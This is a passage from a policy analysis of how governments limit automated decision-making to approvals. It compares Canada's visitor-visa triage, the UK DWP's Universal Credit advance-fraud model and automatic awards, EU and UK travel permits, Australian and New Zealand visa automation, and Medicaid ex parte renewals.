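Visitor visas are different because refusal is common. From January to July 2025, Canada approved only about half of these applications, according to Moving2Canada (2025), an immigration news site. The software has to pick out the safe approvals, which makes automatic approval depend on how strict officers are. If officers start refusing more returning visitors, a retrained model will find fewer groups that reach 99%, and more people will go through a full review.

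The Ukraine scheme shows that IRCC can approve visas without an officer when it chooses to. People fleeing the war could apply for visas and work permits under special rules, and software approved some of these applications by itself. IRCC specified that the system could not refuse anyone, and that officers might still approve the applications it set aside. In May 2022, the department had told the parliamentary committee that officers always made the final decision on temporary resident visas, the official name for visitor visas. By January 2023, when it published the Ukraine assessment, officers no longer made the final decision on all of these visas.

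Approvals-only automation does not require an officer to make the final decision, even for visas. IRCC keeps that step for ordinary visitors, but for Ukrainians it evidently valued speed more than a second look at routine cases. In both schemes, officers made every refusal.

### The promise and the fraud tool

IRCC's 2021 internal playbook on automation contains twelve principles. They require human accountability, and they say that automation must not weaken an applicant's ability to seek a remedy and that "officers should be informed, not led to conclusions." But none of the twelve, as Tao lists them, expressly prohibits automatic refusals. The department's promise not to automate refusals appears instead in its public notices and its AI Strategy. The strategy also says to avoid opaque models when making decisions on applications, whereas the playbook allowed them as long as they were not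 the only basis for a final decision.

The promise limits what a tool may decide or recommend, but a tool may still be used to look for reasons to doubt an applicant. The visitor visa model already does this to some extent, since its decision tree has leaves for refusal as well as approval. When the model puts someone in Tier 3, it groups her with people whom officers often refused, though it does not recommend refusing her.

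IRCC launched the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool for broad use in January 2023, starting with study permits. The tool uses machine learning to find patterns in cases where officers have confirmed an attempt to misuse the system, for example with a forged document. IRCC then uses these patterns to pick out new applications for verification. The department says the tool does not automatically put red flags on files, and that the officers who decide the applications do not receive its results directly. It describes a two-step process with human involvement, meant to prevent officers from refusing someone just because a computer selected their application.

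These are useful precautions, and they support IRCC's claim that the tool doesn't recommend refusals. A forged bank statement is a good reason to refuse someone, however staff came to check it. The harder problem is who gets checked. Suppose two groups each send 10,000 applications, and 200 in each group contain a forgery. If staff verify half of the first group and 5% of the second, they will find about 100 forgeries in the first and 10 in the second. The records will show ten times as much confirmed fraud in the first group, although the actual rates are the same. A tool that learns from these records may direct more checks to the first group. Honest applicants there would then face more delays and a greater risk that staff mistake a genuine document for a forgery. Checking some applications at random would help reveal this error.

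There is also some dispute about how separate the fraud tool is from ordinary decisions. Tao sees a connection between its patterns and the risk indicators in Chinook, the spreadsheet tool officers use to process applications. The Treasury Board Secretariat warned IRCC that adding risk flags to one part of Chinook might count as automated decision-making. These points give outsiders a reason to ask for more than the department's assurance, though they do not prove that officers see the fraud tool's results.

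### "Little to no impact"

IRCC gave three reasons for answering "little to no impact" in the visitor visa assessment: the system automates only positive findings, it sorts applications, and it follows existing law. These reasons describe what the system does, but the question was about its effect on people, including those it does not approve.

An officer would have decided these people's cases under the old system too, so IRCC could argue that they have lost nothing. That argument is fair only if officers treat referred applications as they did before, which the design alone cannot guarantee.

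The department also judged that the applicants were not particularly vulnerable, since a mistake would mainly affect travel plans or attendance at meetings and events. McEvenue and Mann's case study, *Developing guidance for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2021), which Tao quotes, similarly describes temporary residence applications as generally lower stakes than those for permanent residence or citizenship. The comparison is reasonable on average, but Tao objects that some people need a visitor visa to see their family or to reach Canada and claim asylum. Nalbandian gives the example of someone with a dying relative.

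These answers matter because the rating determines how much the department must do. According to Das and colleagues, a level II system needs safeguards such as peer review, quarterly reviews, basic bias testing and a way for people to override it. At levels III and IV, Tao notes, the department must also document in more detail how the system's parts work and what data trained them. A different answer about rights might not have raised the visitor visa system to level III, because the questionnaire asks many other questions about risk. But departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and Tao found no federal body that had rated one of its own systems above level II.

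IRCC's internal view of automatic approvals is more cautious. In a governance document that Tao obtained, the department contrasted low-risk uses, such as sorting emails, with the tool for spouses and partners in Canada, which it called "a higher-risk use case" that needed heavier governance because it approved eligibility instantly without an officer's review. IRCC's reply to Parliament, *CIMM* (2023), lists the tool at level II, the same rating as the visitor visa system.

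## What has the UK promised Universal Credit claimants, and what does its system do?

Canada's immigration department lets its tools approve applications but not refuse them. DWP, the UK's benefits department, restricts automation mostly according to the technology used rather than the outcome. It promises that artificial intelligence will not decide whether a claimant gets paid, but it lets ordinary software make decisions about benefits, including some that leave people with less money.

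### The assurances since 2023

In May 2023 an MP asked whether the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used automated decision making. DWP replied that it did, "in some services and processes", but without AI. It added that claimants could seek a review or an appeal in every benefit process. When the MP asked for a list of the services, DWP accepted that some of these decisions came under Article 22(1) of the UK GDPR, the data protection rule on significant decisions that software makes alone.

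DWP seems to have made its fullest promise later that year, when it said that it would not use AI to replace human judgment "to determine or deny a payment to a claimant", and that "a human agent always makes final decisions". Taken literally, the second statement was wrong, because the department had already told Parliament that software made some decisions. It makes more sense as a promise about cases in which AI plays a part, since the rest of the answer was about those cases.

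This promise is stricter in one respect than approvals-only automation. "Determine" presumably includes granting, so AI isn't allowed to approve a payment either. But the promise covers only AI, so a program that follows fixed rules could refuse a claim outright without breaking it.

Viscount Younger, then a DWP minister in the House of Lords, gave a version of the promise with different limits when a peer asked what share of decisions about overpayments and debt were automated. He said that the department did not use "automation", a wider word than AI, to replace human judgment, but he was speaking only of staff "investigating fraud and error". This version does not cover a claimant whose payment falls because of a routine calculation, since she is not under investigation.

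On 28 July 2025 another minister, Western, told MPs that DWP used automated decision-making in some areas "to make benefit awards", again without AI (Western, 2025, *Department for Work and Pensions*). The same day, Western repeated the promise that AI would not determine or deny a payment, but left out the part about a human agent (Western, 2025, *Social Security Benefits*). In its privacy policy, the *Personal information charter*, DWP also makes this shorter promise and adds that it will make a significant decision by automated processing alone only if the law allows it.

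The newest assurances are about notifying people of automated decisions. In January 2026, Western (2026) said in *Department for Work and Pensions* that DWP tells customers when it has made an automated decision in their case, and how to ask for a person to review it. Three weeks later, Western (2026) said in *Social Security Benefits* that DWP tells them when such a decision "may have been made". The later wording could describe a general notice on a letter, which would not help a claimant work out whether software had set her own payment.

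The department nevertheless repeated the broad claim in April 2026. Discussing the model that DWP uses to check requests for advances, a spokesperson said that "Real people always make the final call" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

### Paying before checking

New claimants normally wait five weeks for their first Universal Credit payment. Anyone who cannot manage until then can ask for an advance, an interest-free loan of up to the estimated amount of that payment, which DWP takes back out of later payments. The Institute for Fiscal Studies reports in its *Universal credit review* that 44% of new claimants do not take an advance, some because they dislike debt and some because nobody told them about advances. Nearly a third of all households on Universal Credit are repaying one, according to *Fixing universal credit for families* (2026), by the charity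 Child Poverty Action Group.

An advance is useful because it is paid quickly, before the first regular payment, but that speed also makes it easy to steal. The amount depends on an estimate based on what the claimant has said about herself, so someone who invents three children and a high rent gets a larger advance.

Fraudsters took advantage once people could apply for advances online. In March 2020 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent advances over roughly 18 months. Trendall puts their total value at £98 million to £147 million. That is about £1,000 to £1,500 each, roughly double the average advance in 2024–25.

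Before it had the model, DWP required every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff checked their circumstances before paying an advance. In terms of the earlier calculation, the approval threshold for online requests had been too low, and the compulsory appointments raised it so high that no claimant could get an advance without seeing an official. DWP intended the model to set a threshold between those two levels.

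DWP says the model "contributed to more than halving the estimated scale of the problem," but its contribution may have been small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official, puts the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff rejected after the model flagged them. DWP has no programme of random checks to measure advances fraud, so it infers the total from its wider fraud statistics. Its estimates were £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and zero to £60 million for 2024–25.

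The timing also suggests that the model deserves little credit for the fall in fraud. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the department has used it since May 2022, just after the 2021–22 financial year ended. If so, the model could not have brought fraud down to that year's level. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* puts the start during 2021–22, which would still leave the model little time to affect that year's figure.

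Schofield answered that better controls as a whole had indirectly prevented far more fraud than the £5 million. That is plausible, since a fraudster who expects a check may not apply. But it supports the controls as a whole, and people carry out some of them. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) credits Targeted Case Review, a DWP programme for reviewing claims, with estimated savings of £581 million over the three years to 2024–25.

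### From request to payment

When someone requests an advance, the Universal Credit system sends details of the claim to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. According to *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, the model flags claimants who score above a threshold.

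If neither the model nor any other fraud check flags the request, the system pays it. In 2024–25 the median delay for these requests was 0 days, so claimants were typically paid on the day they asked. If the model does flag the request, it goes immediately to a member of staff, who reviews the available information and approves or declines it. The median delay for those that staff approved was one day, the same as for requests picked out by other fraud checks.

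If staff refuse a claimant an advance, she can request another, and her Universal Credit claim continues. But if the refusal was wrong, she may have to get through the five weeks with no money. The 1-day median excludes her refused request because it covers only requests that DWP went on to pay. It also doesn't show how long the slowest of those took.

DWP provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. About 80% were for new claims and the rest were for people moving from an older benefit. DWP doesn't say how many it paid automatically. It also withholds the number of requests the model scores, citing the crime-prevention exemption in freedom of information law. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, which obtained internal documents, puts that number at almost a million a year in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*. If that figure is right, staff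 reject about one in 400 scored requests because the model flagged them.

The design is close to approvals-only automation, at least for refusals that start with the model. It is less clear whether it keeps the promise about AI. A low score is one of the conditions for being paid without an official's involvement, so AI plays some part in determining those payments. The department could reply that the model only selects which requests staff should check, and that ordinary software makes the payments. Claimants have little reason to complain, since they get their money the same day. But the spokesperson's claim about real people has the same flaw as DWP's earlier claim that a human makes all payment decisions.

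DWP hides the sorting from staff better than Canada's immigration department does. An official who receives a request isn't shown a risk rating or told whether the model selected it. The request might have come from another fraud check, or it might be one of the low-risk requests mixed in at random.

### What "2.9 times more effective" means

DWP also uses the low-risk requests as part of a comparison sample. It divides the share of model-flagged requests that staff confirm as fraudulent by the share that staff confirm as fraudulent in the sample. The result for 2024–25 was 2.9, which is the basis for the department's claim that the model is "around 3 times more effective".

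DWP says that it makes up the sample by combining random low-risk requests with random high-risk ones "in equal proportions". This cannot mean half of each, because the ratio of the fraud rate among high-risk requests to the rate in the sample could then be no higher than 2. Suppose that staff find fraud in 30% of high-risk requests and in none of the low-risk ones. A half-and-half sample would have a fraud rate of 15%, so the ratio would be exactly 2. Any fraud among the low-risk requests would lower it.

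More generally, let *h* be the fraud rate among high-risk requests, *l* the rate among low-risk ones, and *w* the high-risk share of the sample. The ratio is then:

*h* ÷ (*wh* + (1 − *w*)*l*)

The ratio can never be more than 1/*w*, so, leaving chance aside, a ratio of 2.9 means high-risk requests make up at most about 34% of the sample. "Equal proportions" probably means that DWP takes the same fraction of each group, say one request in every hundred, so the sample has the same mix as all the requests the model scores. This reading would also fit DWP's other name for the sample, a "random sample control group".

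On that reading, the ratio compares the model with picking requests at random. For example, if 5,000 of 100,000 requests are fraudulent, and the model flags 2,000 requests of which 290 are fraudulent, the fraud rate among flagged requests is 14.5%, or 2.9 times the overall rate of 5%. But 1,710 of the flagged requests are legitimate, and the model misses 4,710 of the 5,000 fraudulent ones. A model that flagged more requests at the same ratio would catch more fraud, so the ratio alone doesn't show how much fraud the model misses.

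The 5% is invented, but it is probably not much too low. The top of DWP's range for fraud and error, £60 million, is 7.5% of the £0.8 billion it advanced. If the fraud rate by number of requests is similar, at most about 22% of flagged requests are fraudulent, and more than three-quarters of the people who must wait for an official are entitled to their money. The estimate is rough because the £60 million leaves out frauds that DWP stopped before paying. Still, it suggests that the official's judgment matters a great deal to honest claimants, since most refusals would be wrong if officials simply trusted the model.

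There is some evidence that officials don't refuse requests merely because someone sent them for review. If they did, they would refuse low-risk requests as often as high-risk ones, and the ratio would be close to 1. Since officials don't know which requests are high-risk, the ratio of 2.9 suggests that they respond to something in the file. That need not be fraud, though. DWP counts a flag as correct whenever an official then refuses the advance, so a wrongful refusal makes the model look more accurate. And like Canada's decision tree, the model may have learned the mistakes in officials' past decisions.

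The mixing conceals the model's rating better when staff see more low-risk requests. In the example, if DWP adds 1% of the 98,000 low-risk requests to the 2,000 flagged ones, about a third of the pile is low-risk, so an official has good reason to keep an open mind. If it adds 0.1%, less than 5% of the pile is low-risk, and an official who treated every request as suspect would match the model's rating more than 95% of the time without seeing a score. Requests from other fraud checks would change these figures, and DWP has not published the real ones.

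All of these results come from the fairness assessment that DWP published in July 2025, which also found disparities by age and nationality. In it, DWP promised to retrain the model and test it again. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which the Public Accounts Committee published in September, reports to MPs on how well the model works, but the department does not seem to have published a fairness assessment for 2025–26. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its enquiries about the model in August 2026, and its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) still cites the 2025 assessment.

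### Payments that fall automatically

Most of what a claimant receives comes from the monthly award rather than an advance, and software can reduce that award without anyone deciding to. Employers report wages to the tax authority, HMRC, which passes the figures to DWP, and the system adjusts the award to match. DWP called Universal Credit the "first truly digital welfare service". According to *Universal credit and automated decision making*, the benefit moved the core work of assessing entitlement and calculating payments from people to automated systems.

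The calculation usually works as Parliament intended, reducing the benefit as earnings rise. But an accurate calculation can produce a result that makes no sense. For example, a single mother earns £1,200 a month. Her maximum award is £1,200, and she loses 55p of it for every pound she earns above an allowance of £400. Her employer pays her on the 1st, and the system counts her earnings by calendar month. When the 1st falls on a Sunday, her employer pays her on the Friday before, so the system counts two salaries in the same month.

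| When her two salaries arrive | Award for first month | Award for second month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each month | £760 | £760 | £1,520 |
| Both in the first month | £100 | £1,200 | £1,300 |

She has earned no more than usual, but she loses £220 because she can use only one of her two monthly allowances. She also has to live for a month on an award of £100. If her maximum award had been £1,000, her first month's payment would have been zero.

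Four single mothers with this problem took DWP to court. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the government had acted irrationally by not making an exception for people in their position. Later that year the government changed the regulations so that DWP could count one of the salaries in a different month.

The promise about AI would not have helped these women, because the program was only doing arithmetic. A human decision-maker might not have helped either, since an official who checked every step would have reached the same £100 that the department thought the regulations required. The women needed someone who could depart from the calculation, and no one had that power until a court created it.

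The case also showed how hard it can be for outsiders to challenge a computer system. In *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), the law reform charity JUSTICE complained that in *Johnson* and a similar case, *Pantellerisco*, it was unclear what the system's real limits were and how far DWP could adapt it. JUSTICE was also sceptical of the idea that automation replaces only "rules-based processing steps", a phrase that could cover a wide range of processes, many of them important to the decision.

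The minister said that DWP automates benefit awards. By law, an award must state how much the claimant will get and from what date, as CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023) explains, so software that makes awards also limits what claimants get. If DWP strictly automated only approvals, a person would have to make any decision that reduced an existing payment. Universal Credit could hardly run that way, with millions of awards to recalculate each month, but DWP could at least send an official the cases in which a payment drops sharply although the claimant's usual wage has not changed.

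An award can also be too low because the system lacks a fact that would have raised it. DWP (2026) estimated that claimants could have been eligible for an extra £3.7 billion in the 2026 financial year if they had told the department their correct circumstances. The department calls this "unfulfilled eligibility", and until 2024 it classed these sums as underpayments due to customer error. The estimate shows how much claimants can miss without being refused, though it does not measure software errors.

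### Missed clicks and closed claims

Some claimants lose their whole payment over a procedural step. To get Universal Credit, people must accept a "claimant commitment", a list of what they will do in return, such as looking for work. They normally accept it through a task in their online account. Under DWP's guidance, they have seven days to do so. Even people too ill to work must accept a commitment. For some claimants, the system generates it automatically.

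In 2022 DWP refused 6% of claims because the claimant had not accepted a commitment. Some of these people may have found a job or lost interest, but others plainly had not. CPAG collects cases from welfare advisers, which can show how the process fails but not how often. One man had been caring for his mother until she died. He attended the meeting about his commitment, but then lost his phone and missed the message asking him to accept it online, so DWP refused his claim. A couple with four children lost their claim because the wife, whose first language was not English, didn't realise that she and her husband both had to accept a commitment.

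DWP staff still handle many of these decisions by hand, so a person may well have made the refusals. By law, that official can treat the condition as met if exceptional circumstances make it unreasonable to insist on it, and under the guidance she can allow more time to someone with complex needs. But the record shows an unfinished task and an expired deadline. Unless she looks for the reason, she has nothing to weigh, and her decision is little different from an automatic one. One lone parent who could not use her online account rang DWP twice to explain. Neither official offered to let her accept the commitment over the phone, and her award ended.

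CPAG is particularly critical of what DWP calls "claim closure". The law requires the department to decide every claim by making or refusing an award. After that, it can change the result only by making a new decision, which the claimant can identify and challenge. "Closure" describes what has happened to an account, but doesn't show whether anyone refused the claim, ended an award or treated the claimant as having given up. The promise that a person makes every final decision is less useful to claimants who cannot tell whether a decision has been made.

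A DWP spokesperson told the Big Issue, a magazine sold by people in poverty, that a member of staff always makes "the final decision to determine fraud or error". This promise does not cover other outcomes, such as suspending a claim, because they are not final. In the same article, Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K said that a Universal Credit claim could stay suspended for months during a review. The claimant gets no money during that time, even if the official eventually finds nothing wrong.

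DWP's software can also start the process of penalising a claimant. When she misses a compulsory appointment, the system automatically creates a form referring her for a sanction, which is a cut in her benefit. In July 2023 Younger told the Bishop of Durham that a work coach, the official who deals with the claimant directly, reviews the form before submitting it, and that there were no plans to automate sanctions themselves. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Durham asks about conditionality requirement within universal credit* (2023) records the exchange. The work coach therefore starts with a form that already proposes a sanction, and has to find a reason not to send it.

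### Bank data and the 2025 Act

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 gives DWP another way to flag claimants automatically. DWP can require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits but show signs that the holder may not qualify, such as savings above the Universal Credit limit of £16,000. While the bill was before Parliament, ministers said a match would not by itself be evidence of wrongdoing, and a person would investigate before DWP changed anyone's benefit. In May 2026 DWP told Parliament that sharing bank data would help it identify overpayments earlier and keep claimants out of debt. It also expected to recover money owed to the government more effectively.

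Earlier detection can help a claimant who has misunderstood the rules, because she will have less to pay back. But the money in her account may not be hers to use, a risk the U.S. Congress dealt with in 1988. A minister's assurance that a person will look into the match protects her only if that person asks whose money it is before stopping her payments. If DWP suspends the claim first, an official will still make the final decision, but by then she may have missed several months' rent.

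## Where else may a computer grant but not refuse?

DWP has promised that a person will look into a bank match before anyone's benefit changes. Several other governments have put similar promises into law, staff instructions or the software itself. Their schemes all let software grant something on its own, but they differ widely in how they treat people the software doesn't approve.

| Scheme | What software can grant | What prevents automatic approval | What happens then |
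|---|---|---|---|
| ETIAS (EU, not yet operating) | A travel permit | A match in a database, a risk profile or a worrying answer on the form | Staff issue or refuse it |
| Electronic Travel Authorisation (UK) | A travel permit | Doubtful identity, an adverse record or a declared crime | Staff grant, reject or refuse it |
| EU Settlement Scheme (UK) | Permanent residence status | Too few tax or benefit records, or belonging to an excluded group | The person keeps temporary status, but staff may later remove it |
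| Several Australian visas | The whole visa | Varies by visa | Staff grant or refuse it |
| Several New Zealand visas | The whole visa | Doubts about health or character, an open appeal and similar flags | An officer grants or refuses it |
| Medicaid renewals (US) | Another period of health cover | Data that are missing or suggest the person no longer qualifies | The state must ask the person before ending cover |

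### Permits that need only a clean record

The simplest of these schemes are permits for travellers who don't need a visa. As with Canada's electronic travel authorization, the software issues the permit unless it finds a reason not to. Canada's visitor visa software also needs evidence in the applicant's favour, such as an earlier visit. Rosa would do better with one of these permits, because the software's failure to find her earlier visit wouldn't matter. But the software may wrongly fail to issue a permit to someone who shares a name and birthday with a wanted criminal.

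ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, is meant to let a computer grant but not refuse travel permits to visitors from almost 60 countries, who will pay €20 each. It has not started, so there are rules but no results to judge. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs such databases, says in *Pre-travel Screening of Visa-exempt Visitors for Security and Migration Risks* that nobody can apply yet. According to Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026), the EU postponed the launch again in August. Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, reported in October that there was still no date and that a start in 2026 was unlikely.

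Under the European Union's ETIAS law, *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), the central system automatically issues a permit if its checks produce no "hit". If there is a hit, staff first check that the data match the applicant, which should clear many people who merely share a name with someone else. A confirmed hit goes to a national office in one member state, which must issue or refuse the permit, normally within 96 hours of the application. The office can ask the applicant for more information and, as a last resort, interview her.

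The regulation is strictest about risk indicators, which are combinations of facts, such as age, nationality and occupation, that the EU associates with overstaying or other risks. When an applicant matches one, the national office may never decide automatically on that basis. It must assess the applicant individually and record who made the assessment and why.

Some other hits require the official to refuse. She must refuse anyone whose passport appears in the EU's police database as lost or stolen, or whom a member state has listed there for refusal of entry. She must also refuse if another member state that supplied the data gives a negative opinion, so the official who signs the refusal may not have judged the risk herself. The official makes each of these refusals, but her main contribution is to catch mistaken matches.

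Some defaults favour the applicant. If another country or Europol, the EU's police agency, doesn't reply within 60 hours, that counts as a positive opinion, so a slow reply can't hold up the permit indefinitely.

The UK's version, the Electronic Travel Authorisation (ETA), opened in October 2023. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had issued 24.8 million ETAs by the end of 2025, according to its fact sheet *Electronic travel authorisation*, and it publishes the numbers of grants and rejections. A person makes every refusal, but under the Home Office's staff instructions, *Electronic Travel Authorisation* (2026), officers see an application only if the software can't establish the applicant's identity, a record contains adverse information, or the applicant has declared a crime or involvement in war crimes, terrorism or extremism.

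But officers "must not apply discretion" and must decide on the information they have. They must refuse a traveller who was fined for shoplifting eleven months ago, if the fine counts as a conviction, but after thirteen months that conviction no longer bars her. A computer could compare those dates just as well. Other grounds, such as whether someone's presence would be "conducive to the public good", leave more to judgment, and an officer might make a real difference there.

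Oddly, someone whose permit the software granted has a month to ask for a person to review the decision. Someone whom an officer refused can't ask for a review or appeal. The Home Office reasons that data protection law gives people a right to human intervention only when a decision was fully automated, so an officer's involvement removes that right. A refused traveller can still apply for a visa, and someone whom an officer rejected over her identity can apply for another ETA.

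### How many people the software approves

Australia shows how much the same rule can vary in practice. In response to a freedom of information request, its Department of Home Affairs released figures for visas that software had granted since 2010. According to the department's *FOI Request*, the systems "cannot, by design, issue refused decisions." The figures below are for 2018–19, the last full financial year before the pandemic.

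| Visa | Applications finalised | Automatic grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Travel Authority | 2,739,290 | 2,721,001 | 99% |
| eVisitor | 928,429 | 787,076 | 85% |
| Working Holiday | 184,956 | 103,716 | 56% |
| Five-year Resident Return | 184,036 | 101,570 | 55% |
| Visitor | 2,304,471 | 223,280 | 10% |
| Student | 457,119 | 34,933 | 8% |
| All types in the release | 7,183,111 | 4,178,343 | 58% |

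The overall share of 58% is a little misleading because 84% of the automatic grants were for the Electronic Travel Authority and the eVisitor, which are much like the ETA and ETIAS. Software granted only about 19% of applications for the other visas in the release. The release also leaves out visa types that software never granted, so the share for all Australian visas would be lower.

In Australia, nine in ten applications for the visitor visa, the one most like Canada's, were not granted automatically. The figures don't show what happened to those applications, because they combine grants by staff, refusals and withdrawals. Australia therefore counts the people who benefit from automation much more carefully than those who don't, as Canada does with its 99% agreement rate.

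The shares also changed a lot over time. Software granted 7% of resident return visas in 2010–11 and 55% eight years later. For the eVisitor, the share fell from 83% in 2019–20 to 18% in 2020–21, when Australia's borders were closed because of the pandemic. The few people who applied that year were probably unusual, and officials had good reasons to be strict. But more than four in five applications were not granted automatically, even though the software still could not refuse anyone, so a ban on automatic refusals does not limit how many applicants need an officer's decision.

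New Zealand's immigration agency sends fewer questions to the officer. For the Accredited Employer Work Visa, staff assess an applicant's identity, health and character only if adverse information turns up, according to *Accredited Employer Work Visa use of ADEPT for automated processing*, a paper from MBIE, the ministry responsible, about the agency's processing system. Immigration New Zealand's instructions on automated decisions list what sends a case to staff, including an active appeal, liability for deportation and a government scholarship, though a scholarship is not adverse information. An officer then assesses "the identified area" and decides whether to grant the visa.

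This limit could help applicants. If Rosa's file went to an officer only because of a mismatched passport, and he could look only at the passport, he would have no reason to consider whether a widow with a small pension might overstay. Canada does not limit its officers this way when the software leaves an applicant's eligibility undecided.

New Zealand's rules have allowed some automatic grants since at least 2022, but Biometric Update's *Immigration New Zealand considering digital ID for migrants* reported in 2025 that ADEPT still automated only individual checks and left the decision to staff. In March 2025 the government approved a NZ$336 million overhaul. According to RNZ's *INZ introducing automated decision-making in $336m overhaul* (2025), software will approve visas while staff continue to make the rejections. The overhaul would also connect the processing system for the first time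 to a platform that analyses risk trends, which could influence which cases staff see.

### Residence status without an application

The UK's EU Settlement Scheme lets software grant a status that the person hasn't requested. The scheme protects the residence rights of EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit took full effect, and of their families. Those who had lived there for less than five years generally received temporary "pre-settled status" and can move to permanent "settled status".

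Since 2025 the Home Office has automatically moved some people from pre-settled to settled status. It had made 87,000 such grants by the end of that year, when an estimated 1.4 million people still held pre-settled status, according to its *EU Settlement Scheme (EUSS) status automation update* (2026). In April 2026 it relaxed the test, and the software now checks for 30 months of tax or benefit payments in the past 60. *Automatic upgrades to settled status*, by the3million, a campaign group for EU citizens in Britain, explains that the earlier version required records for at least six months in any 12. A woman who worked for 50 of the past 60 months but spent eight months of one year abroad nursing her father would have failed the old check but would pass the new one.

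The software can't convert children, family members from outside the European Economic Area or several other groups to settled status, whatever their records show. For a while, this did them little harm, less than missing an automatic approval did in any of the other schemes. If the software doesn't convert someone, the Home Office extends their pre-settled status by five years, and they can still apply for settled status themselves.

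On 9 April 2026, the Home Office also began to remove pre-settled status from people who appear to have left the country. It describes the process as having two integrated stages. Software first looks for tax and benefit records that would justify an upgrade to settled status. If the software can't confirm that someone is eligible, the Home Office may then use travel data to investigate whether they have been away too long, starting with people who seem to have been abroad for the last five years.

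The safeguards here are much stronger than for the ETA. The Home Office must contact the person before it decides, and she can send evidence that she lives in Britain or explain why she went away. A caseworker must consider whether removal would be proportionate, taking account of her age, health and ties to the country. If he removes her status, she can appeal. The Home Office requires a person to make both kinds of decision, but it tells the caseworker to weigh everything relevant and the ETA official to apply no discretion. This is partly because losing the right to live somewhere is far worse than missing a holiday. Still, the protection depends on her seeing the message, which goes to the email address and telephone number on her immigration account. Someone who changed both in 2022 without updating the account might learn about the decision only after the caseworker had made it.

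### Health cover that data may only renew

Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, has the clearest such rule of any large benefit. States run it and must regularly check who still qualifies. *Basic Requirements for Conducting Ex Parte Renewals of Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility* (2024), from CMS, the federal agency in charge, requires states first to try to renew each person's cover using data they can already get, such as wage records, without asking her for anything. Through this process "states may only renew eligibility". Before using the data to end someone's cover, reduce her benefits or charge her more, a state must contact her and give her a chance to provide new information. The underlying regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, also covers denials, so it protects new applicants too.

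CMS gives the example of Henry, a disabled man who may earn up to $1,255 a month and own up to $2,000 in countable assets. The state finds wages of $925 and savings of $350. It valued his second car at $1,600 when he applied, and it may assume that the value hasn't changed. His assets come to $1,950, so it must renew his cover.

If Henry had saved another $100, his assets would come to $2,050, and the state could not automatically renew him or drop him. It would have to send him a form, and he might reply that the car is a year older and worth only $1,300. The rule works well here because it lets the state rely on its data to renew Henry but not to drop him.

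Medicaid recipients also learn more about an approval than people in the other schemes seem to. In its notice, the state must identify the information it relied on and ask recipients to report anything inaccurate, so they can find a mistake before it causes trouble at the next renewal.

The rule's weakness is that it only requires the state to send Henry a form. If he never receives it, or doesn't return it in time, he can lose his cover even though no one has found him ineligible. American officials call this a procedural disenrolment. It happened on a very large scale in 2023, when states resumed renewals after a three-year pause for the pandemic.

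Federal rules required states to decide separately about each person, but some state systems tested the whole household together. On August 30, CMS (2023) ordered every state to check its systems for this fault. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023) explains that the fault hit children hard because states cover children at higher family incomes than adults, so a household often includes a parent who no longer qualifies and children who do.

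Suppose a state covers parents who earn up to $2,000 a month and children whose parents earn up to $4,000. A mother of two now earns $2,800. The software should renew both children at once and send a form about her alone. Instead it renews no one and requests more information about all three. She knows she earns too much, so she doesn't reply, and her children lose their coverage along with her. KFF Health News' *Medicaid to be reinstated for nearly 500,000 people mistakenly removed* collected press reports of systems that did the same, flagging whole families for more information and then dropping them.

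By September 21, 30 states had reported the fault, and nearly 500,000 people were due to get their cover back, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). States that could not prevent the error in another way had to stop procedural disenrolments for the people affected. Some states needed months to correct their systems.

The ban on ending cover from data alone did not prevent any of this, and the states may not have broken it, since they had asked the families for information first. But they did break Medicaid's duty to renew each person whom the data showed to be eligible, so the federal government could order them to restore the families' cover. Most approvals-only schemes have no such duty. If Canada's software failed to approve thousands of visitors who met its own rules, officers would receive more files, and the applicants would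 have no way of knowing.

Data checks will soon decide more Medicaid cases. In July 2025 Congress passed a law that will generally require low-income adults covered by a state's expansion of Medicaid to show 80 hours a month of work, volunteering or similar activity, unless they are exempt. The requirement is due to start by January 2027. Where possible, states must use the data they have, such as payroll records, before they ask for proof. An employee with a steady wage may hardly notice the change, but a woman who volunteers at a food bank or cleans houses for cash probably won't appear in those records. She will have to answer a notice within 30 days or risk losing her cover, even though she has done as many hours as the employee.

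### When a visa stops without a refusal

In February 2022 Jeannie Melville, a manager at Immigration New Zealand, told RNZ (2022) that nothing allowed the agency "to automatically decline a visa application". Instructions that took effect that May (Immigration New Zealand, 2022) let an automated system grant several kinds of visa, but also refuse to grant an interim visa, which keeps someone in the country lawfully while the agency decides their next application. People don't usually apply separately for an interim visa, so Melville's statement may have been accurate. But if the system wrongly withholds one and the person's old visa runs out, they are in the country unlawfully, which may be worse than having an application declined.

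Australia's systems for granting visas couldn't refuse anyone, but another automated process could take a visa away. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of Mr D, who was living in Australia with his wife and two children. The immigration department had refused him a protection visa, which is for refugees. He appealed successfully to a tribunal, so the department had to reconsider. Meanwhile he held a bridging visa, which let him stay and work.

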